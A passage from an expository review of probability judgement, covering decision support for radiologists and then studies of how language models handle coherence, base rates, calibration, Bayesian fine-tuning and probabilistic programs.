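Another proposal is to show the program's evidence as a likelihood ratio instead of a probability. A program's probability already includes a base rate, so a doctor who combines it with their own estimate may count the base rate twice. A likelihood ratio avoids this. Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022) had shown the need for something clearer in *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, which found that radiologists overestimated the chance of cancer whether an older detection program's result was positive or negative. *Transforming Clinical Decision Support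 Systems*, a registered trial at the University of California, San Francisco, compares likelihood ratios with ordinary probabilities and includes misleading predictions in half the cases.

An ordinary likelihood ratio would still mislead the radiologist in the opacity example. The program would display a ratio of 3, which is correct for patients in general, but this radiologist has already found the X-ray suspicious and needs the ratio of 0.5. No program can calculate that figure without information about what the radiologist saw.

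A hospital could solve this by asking the radiologist for a probability first and then using a formula to combine it with the program's. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how accurate such a formula could be, measured as the chance of ranking a patient with a finding above one without. The program alone scored 0.85. The combination scored 0.88, better than 86% of the radiologists. Unlike Edwards's PIP, this formula would have to be fitted to past cases to account for how far the radiologist's evidence and the program's overlap. Nobody in the experiment used it, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that radiologists might change the probabilities they report if they knew a computer would adjust them.

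## Language models as judges of probability

A language model is a program that learns from an enormous amount of human writing, mainly by predicting the next word. That writing includes explanations of Bayes's theorem as well as the mistakes of people who ignore it. The builders of expert systems had to choose between imitating human judgement and imposing the rules of probability. A language model starts out by imitating people, so researchers have had to find out how many human errors it picked up and what to do about them.

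### The human pattern in early models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, gave four models a test that Costello and Watts had used on people. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2. The questions covered 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics, such as Greece leaving the EU. For each pair, the researchers asked separately for the probability of A, of B, of both, of at least one, and of each without the other. They combined the answers into sums that must equal zero, including these two:

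P(A) + P(B) - P(A and B) - P(A or B) = 0

P(A) + P(B and not A) - P(A or B) = 0

People's answers average close to zero on the first sum, which has equal numbers of plus and minus terms, but are too high on the second, which has one extra plus term. Sums with two extra plus terms are about twice as high as the second. All four models showed this pattern, though the larger models' sums were closer to zero. Costello and Watts's formula explains the pattern, because the shifts towards 50% cancel in the first sum but one is left over in the second.

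Zhu and Griffiths suggested that predicting the next word is an implicit form of Bayesian inference, like the one in the Bayesian Sampler theory of human judgement. The sums cannot confirm this because, as they point out, answering 0.5 to every question would produce a similar pattern. The pattern shows that the answers are pulled towards the middle, but not why.

### Coherence on familiar and new questions

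Linda the bank teller and the cab problem appear in so many books and web pages that a model could answer them from memory. Newer studies mostly use other questions, though some of these are newer to the model than others.

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compares GPT-5's answers to 78 questions about the 2020 US presidential election with those 553 Americans gave shortly before the vote. People made a conjunction error in 58.5% of the relevant judgements and GPT-5 in 18.8%. When people gave probabilities for Trump and for Biden winning the same state, the totals were off from 100% by about 25 percentage points on average, while GPT-5's totals were very close to 100%.

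The set-up probably made GPT-5 look better at judging probability than it is. Its training data may well have included the election result, although the instructions were to answer as if the result were unknown. It also had access to its last seven answers. The first six questions were each about one candidate winning one state, so when GPT-5 gave the second candidate's chance in a state, it still had access to its answer for the first.

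In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) removed this help by asking each question in a separate session. They gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a share and asked for the probability that the next return would fall in various ranges. They calculated the largest profit a bookmaker could guarantee by betting against the answers. In one especially incoherent set, a model gave 40% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to one or the other, although the first two add up to 78.33%. Betting on these three answers guarantees a profit of about 1.1% of the total stake.

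The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% of the stake for GPT-OSS-120B to 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more coherent models tended to be more accurate. Even GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the researchers added a relevant news headline, and also when they added the remark "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way."

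Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on invented situations that they could not have memorised. In one, three news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the model sees how often each has been right before. Potash asked separately for the probability of closure, the probability that one source, the Gazette, is careful, and the probability of closure if it is careful and if it is careless. The correct answers fit together like this:

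0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Here 0.258 is the probability that the Gazette is careful, and 0.307 is the probability of closure. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent. Their direct answers differed from those calculated from their own component probabilities by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. The other five models had larger gaps, especially when the problem described sources in words such as "usually" instead of giving percentages.

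### Base rates and the decisions that follow

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both old models, did about as well as people on base rates. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on freshly generated problems. Each problem gave the model a list of past cases and their outcomes, then a new case with up to five yes-or-no features. The model stated a probability for the new case and, in a separate question, chose between two actions after being told the consequences of each kind of mistake.

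With no features, the base rate is the only evidence. When Sun and colleagues let GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reason at length before answering, the models made no errors that led to a loss on these problems or on those with one feature. With five features, Gemini and Claude had losses, mainly because their probabilities were wrong. Part of this loss arose because the researchers' correct answers depended only on how many features were present, and nobody had told the models this. When the researchers recalculated the correct answers from the particular features present, the losses shrank.

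When GPT-5.5 had to answer without reasoning, many of its losses came from a different mistake, choosing an action that did not fit the probability it had given. Even when the researchers supplied the probability, it chose the better action only 87 to 90% of the time.

### Calibration

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured how well 15 models' stated confidence matched their accuracy on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several reasonably accurate models scored worse than a calibrated guesser would have. Two models had better Brier scores than the human tester, a modest standard if the tester was one person. More reasoning and larger models generally helped, but newer models were not always better calibrated.

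Open problems in mathematics offer a harder test, because no training text contains the answers. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. It gave a probability for each, then tried to settle the 87 that survived an audit. In pairs of one settled and one unsettled conjecture, the settled one had the higher probability about 71% of the time (a ranking score of 0.714). Such a ranking is useful for deciding what to try first, but it does not establish calibration, since halving every probability would leave the score unchanged.

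### Training a model on an ideal reasoner's guesses

One remedy is to train the model to imitate a program that follows Bayes's theorem. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with an imaginary travel agency. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the customer wanted. Flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. For each feature, the customer has a strong or weak preference for high or low values, or no preference. These five options for each of four features give 5^4 = 625 possible customers, or 624 after excluding the one with no preferences at all.

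The ideal reasoner, which the researchers call the Bayesian Assistant, first treats all 624 customers as equally likely. After each choice, it rules out every customer who would have chosen differently and rescales the probabilities of the rest. It then averages the preferences of those who remain and recommends the flight that best suits this average. It was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Human participants improved from 39% to 47%. Most of the language models hardly improved after the first round.

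Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models in two ways. Some copies learned from an assistant that always recommended the flight the customer wanted, and others from the Bayesian Assistant, including its mistakes. The table gives the results after five rounds for one model, Gemma 2. The training did not include the hotel and shopping tasks.

| | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant |
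|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Online shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 showed the same order on all three tasks. Learning from the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, which are often wrong, works better than learning from answers that are always right, because in the first round the correct answer depends on customer preferences that the model has no way to infer. The Bayesian Assistant's guess is the best one that the evidence allows, and a model can learn how to reach it.

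The shopping result matters most in practice because the products were real and their descriptions varied too much for anyone to easily write an ideal reasoner. The trained models also did better than the Bayesian Assistant with real people, whose choices did not always match their stated preferences. The Assistant assigns zero probability to any set of preferences that would have led to a different choice, so one careless choice permanently rules out the person's true preferences. Pathfinder's expert had caused the same problem by assigning probabilities of zero.

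Training on choices could still have taught the models a shortcut. Sun and colleagues found that training a model only on decisions improved its decisions without making its probabilities more accurate, and that training only on probabilities did not necessarily improve its decisions. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) therefore examined the Gemma models' internal activity. The version trained on the Bayesian Assistant agreed with it 84% of the time, against 69% for the version trained on correct answers. The probabilities for the customer's preferences that the researchers recovered from its internal activity were also closer to the ideal ones. When they inserted these probabilities into the other version, its recommendations moved closer to the Assistant's, though not all the way. The training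 therefore seems to have changed how the model represents the customer as well as what it recommends. These were small models, however, and Qiu and colleagues left open whether larger ones, or those trained to reason in words, would benefit.

### Letting a program do the calculation

Another remedy divides the work as Edwards proposed, except that a language model replaces the person who supplies the judgements, and a separate program combines them. Qiu and colleagues tried a limited version in which the model estimated the customer's preference for each feature and a program used these estimates to work out the best flight. This raised the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro from 51% to 57% and of the untrained Gemma from 37% to 48%. But the accuracy of the Gemma trained on the Bayesian Assistant fell from 76% to 72%, and that of the equivalent Qwen model fell from 68% to 36%. Qwen had learned to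 recommend flights but not to estimate the customer's preferences, so the program was working from poor estimates.

Potash's test directly addresses whether a model judges the parts better than the whole. The table compares each model's direct answers with answers assembled from its judgements of the parts. Errors are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. For example, an error of 0.4 turns a correct 50% into about 60%.

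| | Error of direct answers | Error of assembled answers | Assembled answer closer to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.34 | 0.33 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.37 | 0.44 | 40% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 39% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 47% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 44% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.73 | 0.66 | 49% |

Assembling the answer from its parts guaranteed that it was coherent with them, but did not generally make it more accurate. Gemini's accuracy improved most because its direct answers were poor, while Haiku's fell most because its errors in the parts carried over into the result.

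In a more ambitious approach, the language model writes the whole probabilistic model as a computer program. *Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) makes the general case for joining language models to such programs. Suppose the question is whether Jamal, who has won both his matches, is a strong player. The language model might write a program in which half of all players are strong, strong players win 80% of their matches, and others win 50%. The computer runs the program 1,000 times and keeps only the runs in which Jamal wins twice. Jamal is strong in about 320 of those runs and ordinary in about 125, so the probability that he is strong is about 72%. The calculation follows Bayes's theorem, but all three starting figures come from the language model.

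*Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) combined this method with training. A language model generated more than 10,000 scenarios about sport, health care and everyday life and wrote a program for each. Two small models then learned to reproduce the programs' posteriors. The models' errors fell substantially, even on kinds of scenario that were not in their training data.

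Those errors measure distance from the programs' answers, which Zhang and colleagues treated as the truth. The much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro had larger errors than an untrained Llama 3, perhaps only because it made different assumptions from the programs. Pathfinder's evaluation had a similar weakness, since the expert who supplied the knowledge also set the standard. The trained models' better accuracy and calibration on outside tests are stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues also counted closer agreement with human judgements as a success. That is reasonable where people judge well, but it returns to imitating people, which formal systems were meant to replace.

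### Averaging and repairing the answers

Andrews and Sarkar found that averaging five answers from GPT-OSS-120B improved coherence only modestly, because all five were identical 95% of the time. Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate random variation from lasting inconsistency. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were equally incoherent on average, but most of GLM's inconsistency changed with the wording, so averaging should reduce it. Much of Gemini's persisted across wordings but varied between questions, so no fixed correction would remove it.

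The theorem on repair holds for models as it does for people, but the guaranteed gain can again be tiny. For the three share-price answers above, the nearest coherent set is 41.1%, 39.4% and 80.6%. Using these values instead lowers the total squared error by 0.00037 whatever the share does, or about 0.0001 per answer. That is negligible next to the models' average Brier scores of about 0.2. The original answers were unusually incoherent for the model that gave them, but that model was one of the more coherent ones. Repair would help more with a model like Mistral Small.

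Asking about all 14 ranges in one question removed nearly all of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence without any repair. This shows that the model could make its probabilities fit together when asked for them all at once, but not that they were more accurate.

Incoherence may be more useful as a warning of error. In every model Potash tested, the answers least consistent with their own parts had about two to five times the error of the consistent ones. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because two answers that differ cannot both be right. But checking consistency doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a system could use it to decide which answers to send to a person.

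### The case for relying on more capable models

If models keep improving, the systems built to correct their probabilities may become unnecessary. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) argue that researchers have built elaborate systems to force models to update correctly without checking whether the models still need them. They tested models on forecasting questions, a guessing game about animals, and invented proteins. In the protein task, they gave the model a prior, let it choose experiments and revise its probabilities, and compared those probabilities with the exact posterior.

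The models generally violated Bayes's theorem when they answered without reasoning. When they reasoned first, modern models calculated the posterior exactly and remained consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. Those that could also write and run code came close to the correct posterior even when no exact formula existed. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that extended reasoning greatly improved how models weighed evidence but improved how they chose which evidence to collect much less.

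This is good evidence that designers no longer need to build the calculation around the model. It is weaker evidence against explicit probability, because a model that writes code to compute a posterior is using the same formal tools as Pathfinder, although it decides when to use them and sets up the problem itself. Longer reasoning does not always help. The two most coherent models in Potash's test reasoned for 400 to 500 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900. When a model reasoned longer about one wording of a question than another, its answers were no more coherent.

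The protein task also provides the numbers that a real investigator would have to estimate. In Potash's problems, the models' average error in judging the parts was 0.07 to 0.13 when the text stated every probability. When the text described the probabilities in words, the average error was 0.63 to 0.69, enough to turn a correct 50% into about 66%. Some of that error arises because words like "usually" are too vague for any reasoner to convert into an exact figure.
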